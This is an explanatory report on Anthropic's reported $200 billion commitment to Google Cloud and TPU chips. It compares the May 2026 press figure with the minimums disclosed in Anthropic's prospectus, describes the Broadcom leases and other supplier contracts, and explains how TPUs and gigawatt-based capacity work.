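# Anthropic's reported $200 billion commitment to Google cloud services and TPU chips

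## What was reported in May 2026

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company, and Google is one of its main suppliers of computing power. On 5 May 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that Anthropic had committed to spend about $200 billion over five years with Google Cloud, which rents out computers. Much of the money would pay to use chips that Google designs. The report was based on one unnamed source, and neither company confirmed the sum. In October 2026 Anthropic published terms of its contracts with Google in its stock-market listing documents, and the amounts differ from the reported figure.

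### The companies, and what one rents from the other

Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. They felt that OpenAI was doing too little to control and prevent the harm its models might cause, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic announces massive AI chip deal with Google*. The San Francisco company makes the Claude family of large language models. Much of its recent growth has come from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work. Its biggest expense is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power needed to train its models and run them for customers, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

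Investors in Alphabet, Google's parent company, were watching Google Cloud in 2026. The division was once a distant third behind Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure. By October 2026 it was growing faster than either, and analysts expected it to bring in about $29 billion in the third quarter, according to Mint's *Alphabet swaps buybacks for data centers. Wall Street is getting nervous*.

A cloud provider builds data centres and rents out the computers in them over a network, so its customers don't have to own, house or repair the equipment. Someone with a small job can rent a machine for an hour. A company that trains large AI models needs enormous numbers of chips at once, and no provider keeps that many idle. The provider has to build a data centre first, and it wants a commitment from the customer before it starts. Large contracts therefore run for years. Some commit the customer to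 spending a certain sum, others reserve a certain amount of capacity, and many do both. The same headline figure can therefore describe quite different commitments.

The chips are tensor processing units, or TPUs. Most of the arithmetic in a language model is multiplying large tables of numbers, called tensors. A general-purpose processor does this slowly because it is designed to run every other kind of program too. Google designed the TPU's circuits specifically for this multiplication. It develops the chips with Broadcom, an American chip company, and had reached the seventh generation by October 2025. The best-known alternative is Nvidia's graphics processor, or GPU. Anthropic uses both, along with Amazon's Trainium chips.

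Google supplies Anthropic with cloud services and chips, resells Claude to its own cloud customers, and competes with Claude through its Gemini models. It had also invested about $3 billion in Anthropic before the agreements described below.

### Three announcements and no price

Metz, Ludlow and Alba first reported a possible very large TPU deal on 22 October 2025, writing in *Anthropic in talks with Google for multibillion-dollar cloud deal* (2025) that the two companies were in early talks. Unnamed sources valued the computing power in the high tens of billions of dollars. Google's shares rose as much as 2.3% that day, while those of Amazon, Anthropic's other big backer, fell about 1.5%.

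Anthropic made the deal official later that month. It announced that it planned to use up to one million TPUs, in an expansion worth "tens of billions of dollars" that would bring well over a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026. (AI companies measure their computing capacity by the electric power it can draw.) The announcement was consistent with the leak, though "tens of billions" covers a wide range of amounts.

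On 6 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had signed a larger agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of next-generation TPU capacity, which it expected to come online from 2027. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, called it the company's most significant compute commitment to date, which ranks it above the October deal but does not establish its exact size. Anthropic also disclosed less about the money involved than it had for the October deal. It gave customer demand as the reason for the agreement, saying that its run-rate revenue (the current pace of sales projected over a full year) had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025.

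The same day, Broadcom announced that it would give Anthropic access to about 3.5 gigawatts of capacity based on Google's chips, starting in 2027. Under a separate agreement, it would develop and supply future generations of those chips for Google through 2031. Broadcom disclosed no financial terms for either deal, according to Reuters' *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google’s custom AI chips* (2026).

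On 24 April, Google pledged to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic. It would pay $10 billion at once and the other $30 billion only if Anthropic met performance targets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Google Cloud would also provide 5 gigawatts of additional capacity over five years, with several more gigawatts possible, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Draws Google's $40B Bet in Latest AI Megadeal*. The $40 billion would go from Google to Anthropic, and neither company disclosed what Anthropic would pay Google for the capacity.

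In the same month, Anthropic also signed a multi-year contract with CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company, and agreed to a deal with Amazon that press accounts put at $100 billion over ten years. By the end of April, it was clear that Anthropic's computing bills were about to grow very fast, but the largest commitment, to Google, had no public price until The Information reported a figure.

### The figure and its single source

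Reuters relayed the report within hours. According to Reuters, The Information attributed the $200 billion figure to "a person with knowledge of the matter" and described the spending commitment as part of a recent agreement. The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years* added, from the original report, that the deal would start in 2027 and was part of the agreement under which Google was to supply five gigawatts of capacity. On this account, the $200 billion was the price of the capacity announced in April, which the announcements had left out.

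Spread evenly, the commitment comes to $40 billion a year. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times. The payments would probably start low and climb, because the capacity arrives in stages.

The Information also compared the sum with Google Cloud's backlog, the revenue that customers have contracted to pay but Google has not yet earned. Alphabet had told investors the week before that this backlog had nearly doubled, to $462 billion. The $200 billion commitment equals 43% of that figure, which is the basis for the statement, repeated in most of the coverage, that Anthropic accounted for more than 40% of the backlog. The percentage does not establish that Google had counted this contract in the total, and the reports differ on this point. The Decoder stated that the deal accounts for more than 40% of the backlog, while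 Reuters wrote that the commitment suggests as much. *Alphabet Briefly Surpassed Nvidia In Market Cap* (Ranasinghe, 2026) says only that the commitment could represent that share if measured against the reported backlog.

Outlets also differed on other details. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI together accounted for more than half of a $2 trillion backlog at the major cloud providers, The Decoder put their share at roughly half, and Engadget's *Anthropic reportedly agrees to pay Google $200 billion* attributed all of it to them. Engadget and Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026) both wrote that Anthropic had "agreed to pay" the $200 billion, where Reuters had "committed to spend". "Agreed to pay" suggests a fixed debt, but "committed to spend" could also describe a plan that depends on how much capacity Google delivers and Anthropic uses. None of these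 outlets cited a source of its own, so the evidence for the figure was still one person's account to one publication.

The coverage also includes a separate figure of roughly $200 billion, which, according to The Decoder, Anthropic had budgeted by 2029 for Microsoft, Google and Amazon combined. The reported $200 billion commitment is to Google alone and would run past 2029. If both figures are accurate, either a large part of the Google money falls due after 2029 or the budget predates the Google deal.

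The $200 billion figure was probably plausible in May. The October agreement was priced at tens of billions of dollars for just over one gigawatt, so five gigawatts at a similar rate would cost somewhere in the low hundreds of billions. This estimate is too rough to distinguish $120 billion from $250 billion. It also doesn't show what the source meant by the figure, which might have been a contractual minimum, a ceiling or Anthropic's own forecast of its bills.

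### How the companies and investors responded

Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Anthropic declined to comment, and Google directed questions to Anthropic. Neither company denied the figure, but that is weak evidence for it, since companies often refuse to discuss contract prices whether or not the reported figure is correct. No later public statement from Anthropic, Google or The Information appears to have confirmed or revised the $200 billion figure.

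Alphabet's shares rose about 2% in after-hours trading on 5 May, before the report had been confirmed, and the company briefly passed Nvidia as the most valuable in the world. Ranasinghe put Alphabet's value at the end of that week at $4.8 trillion, so a 2% rise is worth somewhat under $100 billion. That is nearly half the total revenue the reported contract would bring in, before subtracting the cost of data centres. After-hours trading is thin, though, and the stock had already climbed about 160% in a year. The rise is evidence that investors believed the report and liked it, but not that the $200 billion figure was correct.

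Some commentators were warier. Ranasinghe said investors worried that much of Google's backlog might come from one cash-burning startup, which was raising tens of billions of dollars from Google and spending much of it there. Engadget called such deals circular and doubted that they were sustainable. The Decoder noted that shares in Oracle, another cloud provider, had fallen 45% since September 2025, after it announced a $300 billion contract with OpenAI.

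Semafor interpreted the reported commitment as a change of strategy for Anthropic, which had until then spent sparingly by the standards of the largest technology companies. Semafor guessed that Anthropic had begun to run short of compute, which fits the reason Anthropic had given in April.

### The prospectus

Better evidence became available on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic published its prospectus. A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States must first publish this document and file it with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator. The prospectus, also called an S-1 after the name of the form, describes the company's business, finances, large contracts and risks. Investors can sue over material errors in it, so it is better evidence than a remark to a reporter. Anthropic had filed a confidential draft in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic's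 $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. It amended the published prospectus on 2 November.

Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, according to the amended IPO filing described in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). That is about $79 billion less than the figure reported in May. The Information's figure could still be correct, because a minimum can be lower than an expected total, and the two figures may not cover the same contracts or years.

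The first question is what Anthropic owes, to whom and by when, and whether any reading of the published terms adds up to $200 billion. It is also unclear what the money buys. Broadcom announced 3.5 gigawatts in April and Google 5, and the 3.5 may or may not be part of the 5. It is uncertain, too, how much of the commitment was already in the backlog that Alphabet reported a week before the story broke.

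The commitment raises questions beyond the disagreement over its size. Google is investing billions in Anthropic, which will pay Google billions for cloud services and chips, and critics doubt that such sales show real demand. Anthropic's revenue would have to keep growing for years to cover bills of this size, and each company would lose a great deal if the other faltered. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over the dangers of AI, but if Anthropic later judged that it should slow down for safety's sake, it might already have promised money that only fast growth could bring in.

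## What Anthropic is bound to pay Google

The $121.3 billion minimum covers April 2026 to July 2033, and Anthropic must pay it even if the computers it rents from Google stand idle. Anthropic's prospectus also describes other large sums connected with Google's chips. Some are rent on hardware and others are estimates of later purchases, but headlines tend to call them all commitments. On the day the prospectus appeared, MarketWatch totaled Anthropic's arrangements with all its suppliers at $807 billion in potential spending. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* pointed out that this total combines contracts with very different terms, so it does not measure what Anthropic firmly owes.

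### Four kinds of commitment

If a customer plans to use $10 billion of computing over five years but needs only half, its bill depends on the kind of contract it signed.

A minimum commitment is a sum that the customer must pay over the contract's term whether or not it uses the service. If a customer committed to spend at least $8 billion but used only $5 billion of computing, it would also have to pay the remaining $3 billion, which is called a true-up. Anthropic's contract with Amazon works this way, according to Mint. A customer that uses more than the minimum pays for the extra, so the minimum is normally lower than what the customer expects to spend.

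An equipment lease is a contract to rent specific hardware for a fixed term. Under such a lease, the customer owes the full $10 billion in rent even if it switches off half the machines. The customer might find another company to take over the spare machines if the lease allows it, but this could be hard with TPUs. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA said TPUs are riskier to re-lease than Nvidia's GPUs because they suit a narrower group of users, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*.

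An estimate of future purchases doesn't by itself oblige the customer to pay, so a customer that bought about $5 billion of computing would pay about $5 billion. But companies sometimes publish an estimate because they have promised to buy something before settling the quantity or the price. In that case, whether the customer can buy less depends on the wording of the promise.

A ceiling is the most a customer could pay under a contract, and press reports usually mark it with the words "up to". If the contract charges by use, the customer pays $5 billion. Other contracts charge a fixed monthly fee even if the customer uses half the machines, so it can save money only by canceling early. If it canceled halfway through the five years, it would pay about $5 billion, including the fees due during the notice period.

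Looser terms tend to cost the buyer more. When demand for Claude exceeded Anthropic's capacity in the third quarter of 2026, the company bought $5 billion of short-term computing, which it said was significantly more expensive than its long-term contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

### The Google minimum

Anthropic's contract with Google commits it to a minimum level of spending. The companies signed the contract in March 2026 and amended it through October, according to Sean. CNA quoted the confidential draft of the prospectus as saying, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference."

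Anthropic can end the contract only if Google seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach (an "uncured material breach"). Anthropic could not end it because of weak demand for Claude or a lower price from another supplier.

*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the duty to pay the shortfall is subject to "certain adjustments and exceptions", but doesn't describe them. They could matter a good deal, because Google has to build much of this capacity first, and a customer would want its minimum to fall if the data centres were late. The contract probably deals with late delivery, but the terms made public so far don't show how. As Sean pointed out, Google also earns the money only as it delivers the capacity.

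The minimum rose with each version of the prospectus, from $111.1 billion in the confidential draft that Reuters described on 29 September to $114.5 billion in the public filing of 26 October and $121.3 billion in the amendment of 2 November. The end date stayed at July 2033, so Anthropic had promised to spend $10.2 billion, or about 9%, more in the same period. The amendments to the contract probably explain the increase.

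Anthropic amended the prospectus again on 10 November. Its total commitments to all suppliers rose by $5.5 billion, to $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The article did not report whether any of the increase was for Google. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The $121.3 billion is therefore the latest available figure for Google, though a later version of the prospectus may have changed it.

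Sean calculates that the minimum averages about $16.5 billion a year over the contract, well under half the yearly average of the commitment reported in May.

### Broadcom's leases and the later TPU purchases

Anthropic also gets Google's chips through Broadcom. In April, Google Cloud (2026) announced that part of Anthropic's new capacity would come through Google's cloud services and part through TPUs that Broadcom supplies. Anthropic leases the Broadcom-supplied chips for five years, and the rent totals about $161.2 billion before interest, according to *Anthropic披露巨额算力采购承诺* (每日经济新闻, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of the October filing. Some of the equipment went into service in 2026, and Anthropic expects more from 2027.

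The leases are larger than the Google minimum and at least as strict. Neither side can cancel them unless the other defaults, according to CNA. Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips* reports that if Anthropic missed payments or broke certain other terms, a large part of the remaining rent could become due immediately. But Anthropic does not owe this rent to Google, and the prospectus lists it separately from the Google minimum.

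Reuters also reported a five-year TPU lease worth $125.2 billion but did not explain how it relates to the $161.2 billion. The lease appears to be part of that larger figure. If it were separate, Anthropic's lease obligations would total $286.4 billion.

The best evidence that $161.2 billion covers all of the Broadcom leases is the total in CNA's account of the September draft. According to that account, Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners. It gives $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for the Broadcom leases, up to $84.5 billion for Elon Musk's xAI and more than $20 billion for the chip company AMD. These amounts add up to $518.2 billion, so whoever calculated the total did not include another $125.2 billion for the leases.

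The two lease figures differ by $36 billion, which could plausibly be rent on the equipment that began to arrive in 2026. Epoch AI describes a separate company, AI XPV Platform, that buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Investors led by Apollo-managed funds have committed $34.5 billion of debt to it, and the first racks are already in place. The $125.2 billion could then be rent on the larger batch due from 2027. Broadcom's 3.5 gigawatts from 2027 come on top of the one gigawatt arriving in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*, and $125.2 billion is likewise about 3.5 times $36 billion.

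The $125.2 billion lease was probably already in the September draft. Reuters published the figure on 1 October, taking it from the prospectus that was then still confidential, and tied the lease to a Broadcom loan that dates from March. But UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, relaying Fortune, connects the lease with Anthropic Direct, a plan under which outside partners provide the buildings and power while Anthropic leases the computers. It dates the first contracts for this plan to about 30 September, which might suggest that the lease was new and the draft had left it out.

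The remaining TPU obligation is for capacity that suppliers will deliver between 2028 and 2031, which Anthropic estimates will cost it $125 billion to $150 billion. The final amount depends on how much capacity arrives, how Anthropic deploys it, the price and whether certain conditions are met. Because the contracts do not fix a dollar amount, Anthropic leaves the estimate out of its total commitments, according to Hindustan Times.

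This estimate is firmer than an ordinary forecast because Zinner describes Anthropic as having committed to buy the capacity, but there is no fixed price. Google will also not receive all of the money, since the capacity will come from "Google and other providers", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Google's share is not public.

### How hard each contract is to leave

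Anthropic's contracts with Amazon and Microsoft are also minimum commitments, and Anthropic can't end either one just because it needs less computing. Its agreements with SpaceX, which now owns xAI, are much looser.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | If Anthropic needs less | How the contract can end early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | It pays the difference | Uncured material breach by Google |
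| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | It pays the difference | Uncured material breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 (June, according to Sean) | The minimum still applies | Uncured material breach by Microsoft; Anthropic can also cancel undelivered capacity |
| Broadcom leases | About $161.2 billion | Five years | The rent is still due | Default by either side |
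| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | It can give notice | Either side, on 90 days' notice after an initial period |

Anthropic called Amazon its "primary training and cloud provider" in April, but it has promised Google more money over a shorter period. Sean puts the average at $11 billion a year for Amazon, $16.5 billion for Google and $6.7 billion for Microsoft.

Anthropic's contract with Microsoft covers capacity in separate blocks, and Anthropic can cancel any block that Microsoft has not delivered. Zinner's and Sean's summaries mention no such right in the Google or Amazon contracts. If those contracts do protect Anthropic when data centres run late, the protection is probably among the adjustments and exceptions.

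SpaceX's terms have changed as the deal has grown. In May, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, a total of nearly $45 billion, and either party could leave on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The ceiling rose to $84.5 billion by the September draft and $120.5 billion by 26 October. Anthropic now expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which is expected in December 2026. Neither company can cancel until an initial period ends, in January 2027 for some of the capacity and March 2027 for the rest. After that, either can cancel on 90 days' notice.

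From April 2027, Anthropic could leave SpaceX by paying about three more months of fees, or $9.3 billion. If it left Google on the same day, having spent at the average rate until then, it would still owe about $105 billion. The headline figure for the SpaceX deal is nearly as large as Google's, but Anthropic is bound to pay only a small part of it. However, SpaceX can leave too, and Anthropic would then have three months to replace capacity it had built its products around.

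Such exits are uncommon in Anthropic's largest contracts. In the September draft, about 80% of the expected spending was non-cancellable or due regardless of usage, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). The commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, together with the Broadcom leases, make up almost exactly 80% of the $518 billion. By November Anthropic had signed many more contracts, and $213.8 billion of the larger total was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing, buildings and regulatory approval, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026).

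### Whether any reading gives $200 billion

The contract in the prospectus differs in size from the deal reported in May, runs for more than seven years rather than five, and began in April 2026 rather than 2027. The two could still describe the same relationship if the source for the May report was counting something other than the minimum.

The table adds up the candidates. Because the source spoke in May, it uses the September minimum as well as the November one.

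| What is counted | With the $111.1 billion minimum | With the $121.3 billion minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Google minimum alone | $111.1 billion | $121.3 billion |
| Minimum plus all later TPU purchases | $236.1–261.1 billion | $246.3–271.3 billion |
| Minimum plus all Broadcom leases | $272.3 billion | $282.5 billion |
| Minimum plus both | $397.3–422.3 billion | $407.5–432.5 billion |

The published terms come close to ruling out a $200 billion minimum. Even at its November level, the minimum is $78.7 billion short of that amount, and five years of it at the average rate come to only about $83 billion. The minimum might have been higher in May and fallen by September, but every change since September has been an increase. A second binding contract with Google is also unlikely, because the prospectus names suppliers with much smaller deals, including the cloud company Lambda at $41.3 billion,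 and it would be strange to leave out a deal worth $200 billion.

Adding the later TPU purchases brings the total above $200 billion, but only because the estimate for them includes payments to other suppliers. The total would be exactly $200 billion if Google received $78.7 billion, or 52% to 63% of that estimate, which is a plausible share for the company that designs the chips. The dates also fit fairly well, since suppliers will deliver this capacity between 2028 and 2031, within five years of the reported start. The fit is worse if only five years of the minimum are counted, because Google would then have to receive 78% to 94% of the estimate. It is also unclear when Anthropic agreed to these purchases. If it did so after 5 May, the figure published that day can't include them unless the source already knew of the plan.

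The source's figure may include Broadcom's hardware. Anthropic (2026) announced the April deal as a single agreement with Google and Broadcom. Broadcom described its 3.5 gigawatts as part of the larger TPU capacity that Anthropic had committed to, according to CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*. Someone who knew the price of the whole agreement could easily have described it as a deal with Google.

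But the full leases bring the total to more than $270 billion. They may have been smaller in May, though probably not by much. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that Anthropic's long-term commitments had already jumped from $54.6 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $417 billion by early 2026. Press coverage in May also treated the two companies separately, with Semafor listing $200 billion for Google and "a further $63 billion by 2027" for Broadcom. Adding that $63 billion to the September minimum gives $174.1 billion, still short of $200 billion. Based on the published terms, the $200 billion can't include all the Broadcom leases as they stood in September, but it could include some of them.

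One partial combination comes close to $200 billion. Five years of the September minimum, at the average rate, come to $75.8 billion. Adding the $125.2 billion Broadcom lease, which also lasts five years and covers equipment due from 2027, gives $201 billion and would match the reported term and start date. This is weak evidence, because with so many figures to choose from, some combination was likely to land near $200 billion. The source would also have had to count a payment Anthropic owes elsewhere as owed to Google.

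The $200 billion could also be the total Anthropic expected to spend with Google, of which it guaranteed only the minimum. The minimum would then be about 61% of the expected spending, leaving Anthropic ample room to spend less if its needs fell short. Nothing in the published terms conflicts with this. The expected total would include the later TPU purchases from Google, so this explanation overlaps with the one that adds those purchases to the minimum.

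Anthropic's deal with Amazon is a reason for some doubt. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had committed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over a decade, which was close to the binding minimum of $110 billion later given in the prospectus. If The Information's source had described the Google deal in the same way, the figure should have been nearer $110 billion than $200 billion. The source may have been working from a forecast, or from a draft of the deal that later changed.

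Expected spending is probably the best explanation, because it doesn't require an unusual contract or a mistake about who receives the money. But it is the hardest to check, because it would fit almost any figure above the minimum. Zinner concluded that the prospectus does not establish whether the two figures cover the same agreements, and that it therefore can't show that the May report was wrong. Anthropic could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing its own forecast of its Google bill, or Google's share of the purchases planned for 2028 to 2031, but it does not appear to have released either.

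## The chips and data centres the money buys

The capacity announced alongside the Google deal was 5 gigawatts, which measures electric power, not the number of computers. Judging whether $200 billion is a sensible price for it requires knowing what the chips do, how many a gigawatt can run and who supplies the buildings.

### How a TPU works

A language model stores what it learned in training as billions of numbers called weights. To produce each word of an answer, a computer multiplies these weights by numbers that represent the text so far and adds the results. The main part of a TPU is a grid of small circuits that each do one multiplication and one addition. Engineers call the grid a systolic array, after the pumping of the heart, because numbers move through it in regular beats.

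The chip first loads a block of weights into the grid, one in each cell. The input numbers then enter from one side. On each clock cycle, every cell multiplies the number that reaches it by its weight, adds the result to a running total from the cell above, and passes the total down and the input number across. Finished totals come out at the bottom. A number fetched from memory once can be used by a whole row of cells, which saves time and power. In Ironwood, the seventh generation of TPU, the grid measures 256 by 256, according to *Fuse-All MoE Inference Kernel with Load Balancing on TPUs* (2026), so it can do up to 65,536 multiplications per cycle.

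The grid is only useful if numbers reach it fast enough. Ordinary memory limited the speed of the first TPU, so Google gave the second generation high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor. This let the chip read data 30 times as fast, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026). Memory is still slower than the grid. At 16-bit precision, Ironwood can do about 313 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. A model answering a single user needs only about one operation per byte, so the grid would be idle nearly all the time. To avoid this, companies process many users' requests together, so that each weight they fetch is used for all of them.

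The largest models don't fit in one chip's memory, and training them on one chip would take far too long, so Google wires TPUs directly to each other. Each Ironwood chip connects to its nearest neighbours in three dimensions, and up to 9,216 chips form one pod, according to Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*. The chips in a pod can exchange results without using the slower network that connects the rest of the data centre. With so many chips, some will always be failing. ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes how optical switches can replace a failed chip with a spare, after which the job resumes from a saved copy.

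### How it differs from an Nvidia GPU

Nvidia's GPUs also contain circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, alongside thousands of small programmable processors that can do many other jobs, from graphics to weather simulation. A TPU gives up much of that flexibility to be more efficient at the arithmetic AI models need. This suits a company like Anthropic, which runs a few enormous programs and can afford engineers to adapt them, better than a company with many small and varied programs. Google Cloud has said that "one size doesn't fit all", so it rents out Nvidia chips as well as Google's own.

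Software is less of an obstacle to using TPUs than it used to be. Many AI developers write their programs in PyTorch, a toolkit that worked best on Nvidia's chips. In October 2026 Google released TorchTPU, which runs existing PyTorch programs on TPUs without a rewrite, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Expands AI Hardware Push With 2 New TPU Chips*. Programmers still have to write some TPU-specific code to get the best speed.

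Almost anyone can buy Nvidia's chips or rent them from dozens of cloud companies. Google designed the TPU for its own use, later rented it out through its cloud, and has recently begun to let customers install TPUs in their own data centres. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) put the number of TPU customers at nearly 100, including AI labs, trading firms and universities. That is still a small market for anyone trying to find a new customer to rent used TPUs.

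Price is harder to compare. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, attributed Anthropic's October 2025 order to the chips' "strong price-performance", but his company sells them. Google mostly publishes comparisons of each TPU with the previous one, not with Nvidia's chips. The prices companies pay to rent each kind of chip are better evidence, and they suggest that TPUs are cheaper.

### Ironwood and its successors

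The October 2025 order was probably mostly for Ironwood, the newest TPU at the time and the one Kurian named in Anthropic's announcement. The April 2026 order was for "next-generation" chips. ITPro asked Anthropic which model this meant but had received no reply when it published *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*.

On 22 April, about two weeks after that order, Google introduced its eighth generation of TPUs, which comes in two versions. The TPU 8t is mainly for training models and the TPU 8i is mainly for running them, though each can do both. Google expected to make them generally available later in 2026, so they are the most likely chips for the capacity that starts in 2027. Deliveries that continue to 2031 will probably include later generations too.

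| | Ironwood | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Training and running models | Training | Running models |
| Peak speed, in quadrillions of operations a second | 4.6 (8-bit) | 12.6 (4-bit) | 10.1 (4-bit) |
| High-bandwidth memory | 192 GB | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory speed, per second | 7.4 TB | 6.5 TB | 8.6 TB |
| Most chips in one pod | 9,216 | 9,600 | 1,152, of which up to 1,024 active |

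The table overstates the speed gap between Ironwood and the eighth-generation chips because it rates the newer chips on 4-bit numbers, which are less precise than the 8-bit numbers used for Ironwood. Working in 4 bits doubles the speed of the grid, according to *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). So at 8 bits the TPU 8t would manage about 6.3 quadrillion operations a second, some 37% more than Ironwood, though its memory is slower.

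The 8i has more and faster memory because running a model depends heavily on fetching weights. Google also changed how the chips connect, so a message to the farthest chip in a group of 1,024 needs at most seven hops, down from 16. Having fewer hops matters for models that send each word to whichever chips hold the relevant part of the network.

Gupta and Mugazambi say the 8t offers up to 2.7 times Ironwood's performance per dollar for training, and the 8i offers up to 80% more performance per dollar than Ironwood for running models. Anthropic needs chips for both. Most of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

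### Why companies count in gigawatts

A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. AI companies measure computing capacity in gigawatts because electricity has become hard to get. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat called power a "binding constraint" on data centres, alongside chip supply. A site with a large grid connection can take years to prepare, and the connection limits how many chips of any kind the site can run.

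Measuring compute by power also suits long contracts, because the two sides can agree on an amount of power even though neither can know exactly which chips will be on sale in 2030. Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), and some of its deals extend well beyond that.

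*Google Unveils Ironwood, Its Seventh-Generation Tensor Processing Unit for LLMs, Gen AI* reports Google's figure of nearly 10 megawatts for a full pod of 9,216 Ironwood chips, from which XPU.pub calculated about 1 kilowatt per chip. A million chips would therefore need slightly over a gigawatt, which fits Anthropic's October announcement. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a lower figure, roughly 600 watts per chip. The difference is probably the power used by the rest of the pod, such as the ordinary processors, network links and cooling pumps.

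A gigawatt of Ironwood is then about 100 pods. Google says the eighth generation does up to twice as much computing per watt, so Anthropic's 3.5 gigawatts from 2027 could equal up to 7 gigawatts of the chips it received in 2026.

Announcements in gigawatts usually leave out other details that affect the price. Some figures cover only the power for the computers, known as critical IT load, while others cover the whole site, including cooling. "Up to" may mean the supplier has promised less. A total also doesn't show when each part will be ready, and a gigawatt that arrives in 2031 is worth much less to Anthropic than one that arrives in 2027.

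### Which gigawatts overlap

By Tom's Hardware's account, Broadcom's 3.5 gigawatts come on top of the October 2025 deal.

It is less clear how the 3.5 gigawatts relate to the 5 gigawatts that Google announced on 24 April. Broadcom called the 3.5 gigawatts only part of Anthropic's total commitment. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives a single figure of 5 gigawatts for Google and Broadcom together. On that reading, 3.5 gigawatts come through Broadcom and the other 1.5 through Google's cloud. TechRepublic, however, called Google's 5 gigawatts "additional", which might mean in addition to the October deal alone or to Broadcom's 3.5 as well.

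A tally of all Anthropic's deals suggests that the 3.5 gigawatts are part of the 5. The Information counted 14.8 gigawatts in the 11 months from October 2025, at a cost of about $517 billion, according to ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026). If the 3.5 and the 5 were separate, Anthropic's TPU deals would come to at least 9.5 gigawatts. Amazon's deal adds up to 5 more, and two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, add about 0.8. The total would then be 15.3 gigawatts, which exceeds The Information's count even before Microsoft and SpaceX are included. If the 3.5 is part of the 5, the same deals come to 11.8 gigawatts, which leaves 3 for all the other suppliers.

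The 3.5 gigawatts are therefore probably part of the 5, which would put Anthropic's announced TPU capacity at a little over 6 gigawatts. But The Information may have counted less than 5 gigawatts for Amazon, in which case the 3.5 could be in addition to the 5.

Reuters reports that commitments of more than $417 billion in the confidential prospectus cover "3.5 gigawatts of dedicated computing capacity". The Amazon deal alone could exceed 3.5 gigawatts, so the figure probably covers only sites set aside for Anthropic. It may be the same 3.5 gigawatts that Broadcom announced.

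### Two ways to get a TPU

Anthropic rents some TPUs inside Google Cloud, and this spending counts towards its minimum commitment to Google. Anthropic expected the vast majority of the capacity it ordered in April to be in the United States, but did not name any sites in its announcement.

The other route is Anthropic Direct, the plan to lease chips and house them in buildings that outside partners run. Anthropic commits to a building before choosing the chips, so a site leased today can hold whichever chips are best when it opens. Global Data Center Hub reports that the first site began operating in 2026 and that the prospectus lists Fluidstack, a data centre company, as a provider.

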